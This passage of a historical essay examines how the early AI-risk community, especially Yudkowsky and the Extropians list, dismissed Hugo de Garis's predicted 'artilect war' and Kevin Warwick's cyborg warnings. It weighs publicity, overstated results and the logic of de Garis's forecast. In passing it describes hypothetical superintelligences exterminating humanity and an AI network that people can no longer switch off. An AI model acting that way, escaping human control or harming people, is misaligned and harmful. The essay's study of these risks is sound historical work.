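Yudkowsky was also suspicious of people who gave warnings. He recalled being "allergized" against anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He presumed that such people wanted cheap applause or were secretly trying to regulate the technology out of existence, and in 2008 he was still making fun of the idea of a sincere public debate on whether to adopt fire. De Garis was calling for a public debate about artilects. When Yudkowsky accused him and Joy of "acting concerned", he may have been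 applying a suspicion he already had about everyone who talked that way, which would make the charge of publicity-seeking weaker evidence about de Garis.

### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky first had doubts in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could have dismissed this, since he believed that if life was meaningless, nothing would be wrong. But he thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer not to die, and he did not want Atkins to fund something he would regret. So Yudkowsky began to work out how to give an AI a morality that it would not have to discover for itself.

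At first he treated this as a backup plan. His 2001 *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* discusses whether an AI will be benevolent and describes a design meant to make it so. But he still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He recalled that he did not yet know whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science-fiction story finally changed Yudkowsky's mind. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. Then, for his story, he invented a device that was neither intelligent nor evolved but forced events toward a particular outcome. Comparing the three, he saw that each was an "optimization process", which steers the future into a small part of what is possible. Its utility function, the rule by which it ranks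 outcomes, determines which part, and a programmer could put in any rule. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent and still pursue something worthless. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, leaving computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nobody would use.

He dated this realization to late 2002, when he said he knew he had to stop and admit he was not ready to build an AI. A commenter on the 2008 post remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier, and recalled "intense relief" when the work on Friendly AI came out. They may have been remembering different stages of the same change.

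Yudkowsky described his error on SL4 in December 2004, well before the 2008 series. He wrote that he used to be mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. His parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality, he explained, and in arguing against them he had gone too far the other way. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) opens with a similar complaint, that his parents had played down the value of intelligence. Both accounts are his own, so neither independently confirms the other, but they show that by 2004 he had settled on roughly the version he later published.

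All of Yudkowsky's known list comments on de Garis and Warwick date from 1999 and 2000, before he had finished changing his mind and mostly before he had started. In April 1999 he was setting up a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), which announced the list, Yudkowsky barred discussion of "Whether a future is desirable in principle" and most discussion of ethics. He called such questions legitimate but sent them back to the Extropians list. De Garis's main question, whether humanity should build artilects at all, would have been off topic there.

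When Yudkowsky dismissed de Garis, he was trying to build a superintelligence, and de Garis thought the public might want to stop that work. Yudkowsky was not yet a safety researcher, so it would be a mistake to read those posts as an expert's rejection of a rival account of the danger.

### Members who were already worried

Other members did not need to change their minds, which limits how much Yudkowsky's story can explain.

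The best-known discussion of superintelligence on the list at first seems to fit the picture of a community of enthusiasts. In September 1998 Hanson led a debate about Vinge's idea of the Singularity, and later selected fifteen posts from it, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). They are mainly about how fast change would come and whether people could understand what came after. Finney argued that insects can predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them, so people might understand a superintelligence in the same limited way. Hanson doubted that faster computers would bring explosive growth, because progress had sped up for most of human history without brains getting faster. Yudkowsky claimed that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would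 follow between an hour and a year later.

None of the fifteen posts is mainly about whether a superintelligence would harm people. Mitchell Porter joked that he had flipped a coin and determined that a superintelligence would not uplift humans, though whether it would leave them alone remained uncertain. Finney came closest to describing the war de Garis predicted. He imagined a "social shear" in which some people pushed ahead as fast as they could while others hung back, and he did not sound hopeful about how such strains resolve. Hanson answered that economic growth had worked like this for a long time. But Hanson chose the posts and had tried to keep everyone to Vinge's claims about speed, so the selection is poor evidence that members were not worried.

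Three months later Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing about the danger directly. Bostrom was "not at all certain" that a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He thought programmers might control one by giving it the right values. Yudkowsky replied that they should program it to look for correct answers rather than a particular set of answers. The next day Bostrom (1998) wrote that a superintelligence could certainly work out what people meant by "good", but that its makers would still have to build a moral system into it. This was almost four years before Yudkowsky's realization about optimization processes.

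Brown (1998), who had asked why anyone should build a self-improving AI, called doing so an "*extremely* dangerous undertaking". He agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on such a machine, but took this as a reason to wait. In a related post, Brown proposed waiting perhaps a decade to build a sentient AI and using neural interfaces to join parts of a more limited AI to a human mind. He hoped for this, which was close to Warwick's cyborg upgrade, because it would keep humanity's fate out of one individual's hands. A member called Zenarchy (1998) raised a point de Garis could have made about the Cosmists, asking why people would rush to build something they could not control and suggesting that their own intellect had persuaded them that intelligence was good in itself.

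Some people on the list took the danger seriously in 1998, but their worry did not lead most of them to de Garis or Warwick. Den Otter was an exception and leaned toward the Terrans. In November 1999 Yudkowsky credited him with being the only person consistent enough to admit that if he did not want AIs to transcend, he did not want anyone else to either. Bostrom already doubted that a superintelligence would be good, yet he wrote none of the known posts about either man. Enthusiasm for AI can explain much of Yudkowsky's scorn but not Bostrom's silence. Yudkowsky's confessions also don't explain why Finney, Sandberg or More objected.

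### Why they did not go back

Yudkowsky had changed his mind by the end of 2002, so his earlier enthusiasm cannot directly explain the neglect that continued until about 2014. He could have reread de Garis in 2003 and found him partly right.

One reason he did not may be that his view on stopping AI stayed the same even after he changed his mind about AI itself. In 2001, when he first took the danger seriously, he reviewed his old arguments against relinquishment. In 2008 he had more sympathy for people who feared technology, but he still thought enthusiasts were more or less right about the harm regulation would do, and he found the Terran position no more convincing than before.

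Yudkowsky had also reached his new view without help from de Garis or Warwick. His obligation to Atkins, a paper on evolution and an unfinished story led him to it, and when he looked back for mistakes, he looked at his own AI design. He had little reason to think he owed de Garis anything. By his new standard, de Garis, who used evolutionary algorithms to produce his circuits, was one of the people to worry about. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* opens with an unnamed AI builder who admired such algorithms until Yudkowsky persuaded him that finding the right measure of fitness would not make the result safe.

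In his 1990 essay, de Garis worried about "moral circuits", a concern close to a problem that Friendly AI was meant to solve. But in the threads where Yudkowsky dismissed de Garis, members had been discussing the war de Garis predicted.

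## What the press record shows about publicity-seeking

In June 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) complained that de Garis and Joy seemed to enjoy television cameras and did not care about the disasters they predicted. Critics of Warwick made similar complaints, and they tended to conflate seeking attention with overstating what his machines could do and with giving a warning he didn't mean. De Garis and Warwick both admitted seeking attention, and both overstated their results, Warwick more often. There is very little evidence that either man was insincere about the danger.

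### De Garis in front of the cameras

De Garis told *Wired* about the artilect war in 1997, but he also worked hard to get attention for his machines. In January 1999 he was promoting a robot kitten, Robokoneko, which his artificial brain would control. According to Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999), the kitten's developers hoped it would become one of the first superstars of artificial life, and de Garis promised that observers "won't need a PhD" to see there was a brain behind it. At about the same time, the Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University, posted a biography of him for a seminar. It lists nearly 40,000 hits on his website and "hundreds of international media reports" alongside a dozen journal articles and 60 conference papers.

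The brain machine also got into the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records*. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, an article about the Colorado company that built the machine, gives the record title as "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain" and the size as 74.5 million artificial neurons. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later became the Singularity Institute's director of research, gave the record title as "World's Largest Artificial Brain" in a profile of de Garis from about 2001. Goertzel's wording describes the achievement better, because a neuron count measures the network's size and does not show that it can do anything.

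De Garis and Warwick met at a debate in Zurich on 22 March 2000. In the headline of a report on his website, de Garis wrote that he, the Cosmist, had fired the first shot in a gigadeath artilect war at Warwick, the Terran. A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article on de Garis preserves the headline and part of the report. De Garis had asked Warwick, "just out of curiosity", which side he was on, and Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis wrote that he felt a shiver go up his spine and thought of the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, whose intellectual differences had ended in a civil war. It is unclear whether the two men acted anything out, as the headline suggests, because the preserved text describes only a question and an answer.

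The headline also misrepresented Warwick, who belonged with the Cyborgs in de Garis's later scheme. Warwick's position was complicated, and by assigning him to one of two teams, de Garis promoted the shouting match that Sandberg complained about.

Filming for the Discovery Channel began around the time of the Zurich debate. In the notice that Moss copied to the Extropians, de Garis wrote that he had finished three weeks of filming in mid-April, for about ten minutes of screen time. The crew took him to the Atomium in Brussels, to a military cemetery at Ypres, where the German army first used gas, to the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and to an "utterly bleak" landscape in Spain. He was also moving house, and wrote that the work had exhausted him.

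De Garis did not deny seeking publicity. He told Goertzel that he was part of the problem because he was helping to pioneer brain building. He therefore felt "a strong moral obligation" to stimulate discussion, so he tried to "raise the alarm" in the world media. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of seeking attention, because someone who thinks the public should decide whether to allow artilects has to reach the public, and few people read philosophy journals. But it does not excuse the headline about Zurich, which gave readers almost no information about the choice they were supposed to make.

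### Warwick and The Register

Warwick published his warning in March 1997, but he became famous for the chip that a doctor put in his arm in August 1998. He told Times Higher Education that week that it was rather appropriate for a professor of cybernetics to become "a true cyborg". He also used the implant to repeat his warning. The Independent's *Professor has world's first silicon chip implant* quotes him as saying that human intelligence needed to keep up with machine intelligence, and that with implants "humans can stay ahead".

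In an oral history interview by Abram (2019), *Professor Kevin Warwick*, Warwick recalled that a group at Sussex University used to complain about his "publicity machine". He said this was just his sixteen-year-old daughter, who had finished her exams and was photocopying notes about the chip and sending them to newspapers. He had not expected the chip to be such big news, since hardly anyone was interested in his department's other project, a computer system for mixing songs that it was developing with a pop group. But he also recalled that when the team was deciding who should have the chip, someone suggested a female research assistant and mentioned the media. So the team was thinking about coverage before the operation, even if it was amateurish at arranging it.

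Warwick had a practical reason to want publicity. He told Abram that when he took over his department, it had about seven academics, too few students and a need for research income. Farmer (2000) reported that his implant had brought him headlines and "a bundle of scientific research funding". According to Techdirt's *Captain Cyborg Makes It To Newsweek*, he admitted to *Newsweek* in 2002 that he liked publicity and that it helped him get funding.

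The Register, a British technology news site, became Warwick's most persistent critic and nicknamed him Captain Cyborg. It published its first sceptical article, *World's first cyborg*, on 11 October 1999, after Warwick had not answered four phone calls and two emails. The writer called Warwick's academic pedigree impeccable but could find no papers to support his more futuristic experiments. In February 2000 *Wired* put Warwick on its cover and gave him seven pages, and The Register replied with a list of his failed experiments. Dave Green, a co-editor of the technology newsletter NTK, was behind the website Kevin Warwick Watch, which also mocked him.

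By the end of that year academics were protesting too. The committee of Britain's largest AI society objected to the Royal Institution's choice of Warwick to give its Christmas lectures, a televised series for children. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, wrote on the committee's behalf that Warwick was "a masterful self-publicist on fashionable but debatable science". Warwick dismissed the complaint, saying the lectures were meant to excite children about science. The Royal Institution's director of operations told Times Higher Education, in *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000), that the institution had received 28 complaints, several remarkably similar, and that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin".

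Warwick gave a similar answer the following autumn. He told *The Guardian* that most of the media reported his work well, and that putting himself out on a limb "probably makes a few people jealous", according to The Register's *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001). Jealousy might explain why some critics were so keen to attack him, but it would not show that their criticisms of his results were wrong.

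### Overstated results

The critics' strongest argument was about the word "cyborg". The 1998 chip sent out an identifying signal when a transmitter in the building prompted it. Colton pointed out that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have had the same effect, as long as he was dressed. A year later, The Register's *Did Captain Cyborg implant a dog tracking chip?* (2001) identified the chip as the kind vets put into pets. Warwick told Abram that manufacturers used such chips to identify computers.

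In *I, Cyborg*, Warwick answered people who said that patients with pacemakers had been cyborgs long before him. *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg* (Green, 2002) summarizes his reply that those devices repair a defect, while he was giving a healthy body new abilities. That distinction works fairly well for his 2002 implant, which was connected to his nerves and let him sense distance by ultrasound, but not for the 1998 chip, because he could have opened the same doors by carrying the chip in his pocket.

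Warwick also made large promises before his second implant was ready. The Register's *Captain Cyborg* (2001) covers a radio programme in which he talked about using implants to counteract pain and communicate with his wife, when the interviewer could see only some circuit boards six inches square. Green wrote that Warwick had predicted implants would transmit emotions and sexual arousal, but that what he achieved with his wife was closer to Morse code. The Register also reported that he claimed more than 300 academic papers while a search found fewer than 50, though a search can miss papers.

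Warwick's critics exaggerated as well. In October 2001 The Register predicted that the finished device would have none of the abilities he had promised. The next year Warwick controlled a robot hand over the Internet, one of the things he had promised to do.

Warwick's clearest overstatement came in September 2002, soon after the murder of two schoolgirls in Cambridgeshire. Wilson (2002), in *Girl to get tracker implant to ease parents' fears*, reported that he planned to put a chip in an eleven-year-old girl so that her parents could locate her through the mobile phone network if she were abducted. Warwick said that parents would "at least be in with a chance" of finding their children alive, and he wanted ministers to consider implants for all children. He admitted he had not worked out how to recharge the battery, but he expected a doctor to fit the device within months and said he would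 not waste the family's time on something that could not work. Out-Law's *Girl to be chipped with tracking device* quotes The Register's objection that the device would make Warwick a fortune if it existed, but that it plainly did not. The family later withdrew because of the media interest, and the girl never had the implant.

Warwick had been more cautious four years earlier. After the 1998 experiment, a couple asked him whether a chip would be suitable for tracking their autistic child, who often wandered off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* gives this as an example of the ethical questions that Warwick said he was not prepared to answer as a scientist.

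De Garis exaggerated too, mostly about size. The abstract for his talk *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* says he expected to reach his target of a billion neurons on time. The machine in the Guinness book had less than a tenth of that. In the account that Broderick passed on in 2002, de Garis described an artificial brain of "nearly 100 million" neurons, but his figures, 64,000 modules of 1,000 neurons each, come to 64 million. When people called the machine a dud, he replied that it worked once it had proper wiring and air-conditioning.

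De Garis did not exaggerate how close the danger was. He told Goertzel that real AI was "still many decades away" and that nobody had a clue how the brain worked. His forecast of a war late in the century depended on future improvements in chips and brain scanning, so it would have been no weaker even if his machine had been a complete fraud. Warwick, by contrast, offered the robots in his own laboratory as evidence for his ten-year forecast, so a listener who stopped believing his reports about them had good reason to stop believing the date.

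### Did they mean it?

Some of de Garis's behaviour supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that he did not mean the warning. He kept building brain machines and had $100,000 of his own money in the laboratory that funded them. He also sounded enthusiastic in public. The Wikipedia article quotes him as saying of artilects, in the *New York Times Magazine* of 1 August 1999, "These machines are godlike. It is human destiny to create them." His Zurich headline called him a Cosmist, which fits poorly with his later claim to be a Terran in public. People who followed him in the press in 1999 and 2000 would have read about a Cosmist and could fairly doubt that he wanted anyone to stop him.

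However, de Garis could want to build artilects and still believe they would cause a war. The dates also count against the idea that he invented the danger to promote his machines, since he wrote his artilect essay in 1989, before he had a brain machine to promote. And a philosophy journal was an unlikely place to become famous.

Warwick's dates are similar, since he published his warning seventeen months before the implant, though he had a book to sell at the time. In 2008, long after the headlines had faded, he was still presenting the cyborg upgrade as a way to outwit superintelligent machines, as Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* reported. In 2019 he told Abram that he had a positive vision of the future, in which people link their brains to AI, and a negative one, in which they do not and AI acts against them. In the negative vision, people defer to an AI network that they can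 no longer switch off, and "we lose our lives". He had made the point about switching off the network in 1997. Because he repeated the warning for twenty-two years, it is hard to dismiss as a stunt to publicize the chip, though the repetition does not prove that he believed it.

Warwick had more to gain than de Garis from people believing him. If machines were about to overtake humans and implants were the way to keep up, Warwick's research was urgent. De Garis was giving the public a reason to close his own laboratory. There was therefore more reason to suspect Warwick's motives, but on the mailing list Yudkowsky accused de Garis and praised Warwick.

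### How much publicity can explain

A reputation for exaggeration is a good reason to doubt claims that depend on trusting the speaker, but a much weaker reason to ignore an argument that anyone can examine. People could ask whether humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, or whether societies would split violently over artilects, without trusting Warwick or de Garis. If members of the early risk community rejected those arguments because of the stunts, they made an understandable mistake. Nobody can examine every argument, and a speaker's reputation is a quick way to decide which ones to read.

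Warwick's reputation could also harm people associated with him. The Register's *Waking up to Warwick* (2000) includes a letter from a Reading graduate whose interviewer had read Warwick's books and concluded that a degree in cybernetics was fiction. The graduate was taking the word "cybernetics" off his CV. Transhumanists and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had a similar reason to keep their distance from Warwick. The press had mocked Warwick most in Britain, where the institute was based, but there is no direct evidence that anyone there avoided him for that reason.

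The AI-risk community could not consistently have adopted the AI society's objection to Warwick. Colton grouped him with the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that computers would never be intelligent, because both made predictions about the distant future of AI. The committee's members avoided such predictions and worked on proving theorems and harmonizing melodies. By that standard, Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were no more respectable than Warwick. Yudkowsky's five-year forecast of 1998 was at least as bold as anything Warwick told the newspapers.

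Members did not object to publicity as such. The Singularity Institute itself wanted public attention. In 2001 people on SL4 were discussing how it should handle the media, and from 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a series of public conferences with famous speakers. It did not implant chips in anyone or announce the first shot of a war, so members could consistently approve of its methods and dislike de Garis's. Their objection would then have been to a particular kind of publicity, and they would still have needed another reason to reject the two men's warnings.

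Goertzel judged de Garis's ideas on their merits, despite the television showmanship. A colleague had asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not", and he answered in the profile that de Garis was certainly not crazy. He admired the hardware and thought the dilemma over AI "real and inescapable". But he found the forecast of an artilect war much less convincing, because he expected any future world war to be about religion, money and national pride.

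The timing also does not fit well with the idea that publicity-seeking led the community to sideline de Garis. Finney described the artilect war to the Extropians in August 1997, before the Guinness record, the Zurich headline and the Discovery film. De Garis was much less notorious then, but even so, no one is known to have argued with him at length.

Publicity may have mattered more for leaving out the two men's reasoning. Most of the list's discussions of them began with a news story or a broadcast, which usually gave members only a conclusion and a picture. For example, the Foresight Institute relayed a CNN story about Warwick's second implant under the heading "those-wacky-English", and the item does not mention his warning. The film that Moss saw had skulls and an atomic bomb in it, though anyone who wanted de Garis's reasoning could have read his 1990 essay online.

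## Inevitable war and the question of remedies

Members of the Extropians list mocked the artilect war but seldom discussed why de Garis expected it. He gave his reasons at length in the 2001 book and more briefly in the 2008 conference paper. They amount to an argument in six steps:

1. This century's technology will make artilects possible.
2. Machines will improve slowly enough for the public to see what is coming and argue about it.
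3. People will split into Cosmists and Terrans.
4. Neither side can give way. Terrans will accept no risk of human extinction, and Cosmists value one artilect above all of humanity.
5. Each side will therefore be ready to kill the other, and the Terrans will have to strike before the artilects exist.
6. A war with late twenty-first-century weapons will kill billions of people.

De Garis supported the first step with Moore's law, the trend by which the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. In 2008 he projected that by about 2020 engineers would be able to store one bit on a single atom, and that a hand-held machine could then perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. He estimated the human brain's rate at up to 10¹⁶, based on a hundred billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, signalling up to ten times a second. Chips were still far from one bit per atom in 2020,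 but his argument for this step doesn't depend on that date. He also acknowledged that speed alone might not produce intelligence. He expected neuroscience to supply the design, and argued that since a pregnant woman's body can turn food into a thinking being, engineers will eventually learn to make one too.

The second step is there because people need time to form armies. A reader of de Garis's website had objected that machines might improve too fast for any war between humans, and de Garis wrote that this criticism made him think the most. He called the interval between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time". He conceded that if it lasted less than about five years, there would be no artilect war, though machines might still fight humans. He expected it to last much longer because the brain is so complicated. In an interview with Bayley,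 *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he relied on the same assumption to reject the idea of a war between humans and machines, arguing that people would become alarmed before the machines were very clever.

Some of de Garis's listeners expected the rise to superhuman intelligence to take much less time than he did. In 1998, Yudkowsky expected it to take a year at most. Anyone who agreed with Yudkowsky had a good reason to think the artilect war would never start. No one on the list is known to have raised this objection, although it is better than most of the objections members did raise.

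De Garis had some evidence of his own for the third step. He used to end his lectures by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about one in ten to be Cosmists, but the audiences split roughly evenly. However, people who go to a lecture on artificial brains are an unusual sample, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis also noticed that most of them were as torn as he was. He concluded that an even split would make the conflict more bitter, but people who can see both sides are unlikely to join a war of extermination.

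He also did not expect the split to stay even. In the book he predicted that fear would turn most people into Terrans, and that every country would probably adopt Terran policies in the end. The Cosmists would then be fugitives, so he had to explain how they could still fight a war. In the scenario he thought most plausible, several hundred of them settle on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and develop a weapon better than anything on Earth. But in a later chapter he concluded that fleeing Cosmists would not get away, because billions of people on Earth would invent better weapons than one small colony could. If that is right, the Terrans could win without billions of deaths.

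### Why neither side would give way

The argument depends most on the fourth step. If either side could settle for less than it wanted, the two camps would remain political parties. The argument requires only a few Cosmists to be unyielding, since de Garis thought a few hundred could build an artilect, but it requires far more of the Terrans, who would have to prefer a world war to any risk at all.

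That preference is hard to justify on de Garis's own figures. Counting only people now alive, Terrans who killed five million Cosmists to protect eight billion people could expect to save more lives than they took only if the chance that artilects would exterminate humanity exceeded one in 1,600. If the war killed four billion, that chance would have to exceed one in two. De Garis wrote that the chance of extermination "may be remote". A Terran who agreed with him, and who expected the war he predicted, would have strong reason to bargain.

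There are two ways to rescue the step. Terrans might care about all the generations that extinction would prevent, in which case even a small chance of extinction could outweigh four billion deaths. Or they might start the war believing it would be short. De Garis took the second way in 2008, in a scenario where the Terrans seize the world government and plan a quick purge of a few million people, but find that the Cosmists have prepared for it. Wars have started from that kind of mistake, but people can avoid mistakes, and de Garis was arguing that the war was nearly unavoidable.

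His fifth step is stronger. He compared the standoff to the balance of nuclear terror between the United States and the Soviet Union, an awkward comparison for him because those countries never fought each other directly. Unlike them, however, the Terrans could not safely wait, because each year of delay would weaken their position and they would have no chance of winning once artilects existed. A side that expects to become helpless has a motive to attack early even if it would prefer peace. No one on the Extropians list is known to have answered this point.

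De Garis was inconsistent about how likely war was. In the 2008 paper he wrote in one place that the dispute would result in a major war, in another that it might lead to one, and in a third that one was likely. His argument supports "might" fairly well, but "would" requires the assumption that nobody would accept a compromise.

### The gigadeath figure

De Garis reached his figure of billions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. The 2008 paper gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He gave no equation, but it is easy to reconstruct the calculation. The Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815 and the Second World War in 1945, 130 years later. Over that time the number of deaths grew by a factor of 50 to 100. If it grows by the same factor over the next 130 years, a major war in 2075 will kill

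50 million × 50 = 2.5 billion people, or
100 million × 100 = 10 billion people.

The second answer is more than the number of people now alive. The lower curve fits the First World War well, giving about 22 million deaths for 1918. So de Garis did not make up his figure, and the three wars he chose lie close to a curve of this kind.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions, however:

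| Assumption | Deaths in a major war in 2075 |
|---|---|
| De Garis's figures, growing by a constant factor | 2.5 to 10 billion |
| De Garis's figures, growing by a constant amount | 100 to 200 million |
| The same constant-factor method, but with 4 million Napoleonic deaths | 0.6 to 2.5 billion |

Four million is well within historians' range for the Napoleonic Wars. The shape of the curve also depends on which wars are included. The Taiping civil war in China had killed about 20 million people or more by 1864, when the curve shows only four to six million. If that war is included, deaths rise steeply by the middle of the nineteenth century and then hardly rise until after 1918.

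Even if the curve fit the data well, it would estimate only how many people a major war might kill, not whether one will happen. There has been no war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945, so nobody knows whether the curve still holds. De Garis also cited the total number of people killed for political reasons in the twentieth century, which he put at 200 million in 2001 and 300 million in 2008. That total includes purges and genocides over a hundred years, so it does not belong on a graph of single wars.

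De Garis did not need the graph to show that a war could kill billions, because he had already mentioned in the 1990 essay that a large nuclear war could do so. That is a sound reason to fear any war between major powers late in the century. But a few hundred colonists on an asteroid are not a major power, and the danger of nuclear war does not show that a conflict over artilects would reach that scale.

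### What de Garis asked people to do

The best evidence that de Garis was a fatalist is in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), an article for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website. In it he wrote that he saw "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war, so relentless is the logic". But he also said that he was raising the alarm so that humanity could "nip the rise of the 21st century artilect in the bud" if it chose to. If humanity can do that before the Cosmists are strong enough to fight, it can avoid the war.

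De Garis had also discussed remedies from the start. In his 1990 essay, he considered a ban or moratorium on artilects. He doubted that a world state able to enforce one would exist in time, but he argued that the danger was itself a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world government within a generation. He also suggested moving the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and take the consequences, though he recognized that the artilects might come back.

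In the 2001 book, de Garis described eight ways humanity might avoid the catastrophe and explained why he doubted each. In one, which he called "definitely a plausible scenario", people get used to the artilects, which then leave the planet. In another, the Cosmists escape into deep space and build artilects that leave the solar system. He wrote that this might be what really happens. He rejected both because he thought the Terrans would refuse to take the risk in the first case and would hunt the Cosmists down in the second. His pessimism about these remedies rests on the same assumption as his prediction of war, that Terrans never compromise, so it is not separate evidence that war is inevitable.

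The eight do not include an international agreement that holds. Elsewhere in the book, de Garis described a disaster involving intelligent machines that frightens the public, after which the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. He expected the ban to fail because countries that depended on the industry would resist it, Cosmists would go underground, and governments would have to spy on everyone if people could build artilects in a basement. Anyone who proposes a ban has to answer these serious problems of enforcement, but they do not make war certain.

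De Garis mostly asked for a public debate about artilects, to begin decades before anyone could build them, and he wanted individuals to decide which side they were on. He hoped to reach people with a Hollywood film because he expected few of them to read the book. He asked readers to write to him if they could think of a plausible way to avoid the catastrophe, so that he might sleep better. In 2008 he appealed to philosophers to create a field of "artilect ethics". But he never explained how a debate would prevent the war. In his own scenario, political parties grow out of the debate, and then extremists begin to sabotage factories and assassinate company heads.

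De Garis's friends had complained that he expected everyone to choose a side but would not choose one himself, so he declared himself a Cosmist at heart. He explained why with a story in which an alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that it can never evolve into anything larger, which means there are never any animals, people or Beethoven. He thought that would have been a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", and that humanity was now in the bacteria's position. In the article for Kurzweil's site, he wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than artilects never being born, and admitted that this sounded monstrous.

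De Garis supported Cosmism because of what he thought was worth having, and he predicted the war because of what he thought other people would do, but holding both positions troubled him. His second wife's mother had died at Auschwitz, and the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. In his book he asked himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die. He answered that part of him would and part of him found the idea repulsive, so he would have to live with the dilemma.

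However, de Garis's Cosmism limited the remedies he could offer. The simplest way to avoid the war would be for everyone to agree never to build artilects, and he would have regarded that as a cosmic tragedy. He could tell people who wanted to prevent the war what might cause it, but they could hardly rely on him to work for a lasting ban.

The charge of fatalism therefore fits de Garis's forecast but not the rest of his writing. It also explains little about why the early risk community sidelined his warning, since only three members of the Extropians list are known to have complained about missing or unworkable remedies. His 1990 essay, which proposed a moratorium and a world government, was on his web page by March 1999, but no one on the list is known to have discussed either proposal. A problem without a good solution can also attract people who like hard problems, as the problem of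 making AI friendly later did.

### Whether the cyborg upgrade would work

Warwick proposed two remedies, the cyborg upgrade and an anti-proliferation treaty. It therefore makes little sense to call him a fatalist, and the Extropians cannot have rejected him for lacking remedies.

De Garis included the upgrade among his eight ways out, and he found the case in which everyone converts "harder to judge" than the others. But he expected rich countries to convert before poor ones. He also expected many people to refuse, as the interview site Singularity Weblog reports too. He thought the Terrans would become more frightened once they could no longer tell by sight who was human.

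He also doubted that an upgraded person would remain a person. In the book he imagines a young mother who has a sugar-crystal-sized grain of artilect material added to her baby's brain. The baby then does only about a trillionth of its thinking with the human part, so in effect the mother has killed it. With the figures in the 2008 paper, the human share is even smaller. A brain performing 10¹⁶ operations a second, joined to a hand-held artilect performing 10⁴⁰, contributes one part in 10²⁴.

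De Garis made this his main complaint against transhumanists. In *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* (2012), he wrote that a cubic millimetre of sand has a quintillion times the computing capacity of a brain. He had told Bayley that the factor for a grain of sand was about a billion, so he was not careful with such numbers. These figures also measure possible computing speed, which he knew was not the same as intelligence. By then he and the early risk community were rejecting each other. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) reported that he had called transhumanists, and the Singularity Institute in particular, delusional about the rise of machines smarter than humans.

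His objection is a good one even if the true factor is only a thousand. When the machine part does nearly all the thinking, it will mostly determine what the combined being does. People would then need to make sure that this part served the human one, which is much the same problem they would face with a standalone machine. Upgrading in small steps and stopping if something went wrong, as a defender of Warwick could propose, would help at first. But a machine with no slow human brain attached might do better than a cyborg, and anyone who wanted to keep up would have to let the machine part take over more of the work.

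The upgrade also fails people who do not want it. It might save some people from the machines, but if intelligence brings dominance, as Warwick argued, upgraded humans will dominate everyone else. Warwick's treaty would have protected people without the upgrade too, and it deserved more attention than it got.

### Whether announcing two camps helps to create them

Sandberg objected that de Garis might be helping to cause the war by promoting two opposed camps. He described this as, in a way, "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

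This could happen in at least two ways. People who hear that they must be either Cosmists or Terrans may stop looking for positions in between. They also have a reason to arm first if they hear that the other side will one day try to exterminate them. De Garis's first-strike reasoning makes this second danger worse, because it becomes truer as more people believe it. The online teams that den Otter mentioned in 1999 asked people to take sides decades before there was anything to fight about.

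In the 2001 book, de Garis answered a version of this objection, namely that raising the alarm could bring the war forward. He accepted that it could, but thought humanity more likely to survive a war among humans than an attack by artilects. He also argued that if people kept quiet, brain builders would push on until it was too late for anyone to decide.

De Garis could have replied better by starting from Sandberg's concession that there would be strong tensions over AI. If those tensions come from a real disagreement about a real danger, they will appear whether or not anyone predicts them, and people who have thought about them early have a better chance of settling them peacefully. In that case de Garis was reporting an existing conflict of interests, like someone who warns of war between two rival states. The few Extropians who discussed his teams also showed little eagerness to join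 either one, and Spike Jones and Yudkowsky both wanted a third.

This reply defends the warning but not de Garis's framing of it. He insisted on a binary choice between building artilects and not building them. Yet his own book asks whether to limit robots' intelligence so that they are clever enough to be useful but not clever enough to be a threat. He could have asked his audiences to vote on this middle position. Sandberg was right that de Garis made compromise harder to imagine, but there is little sign that he made war more likely, since so few people took up his labels.

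### Calls for a halt in 2025 and 2026

In June 2000 Yudkowsky dismissed relinquishment as utterly unrealistic. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they called for an international treaty to halt the work. Under the treaty, states would monitor the chips needed to develop such machines and, as a last resort, attack a data centre operated in violation of it.

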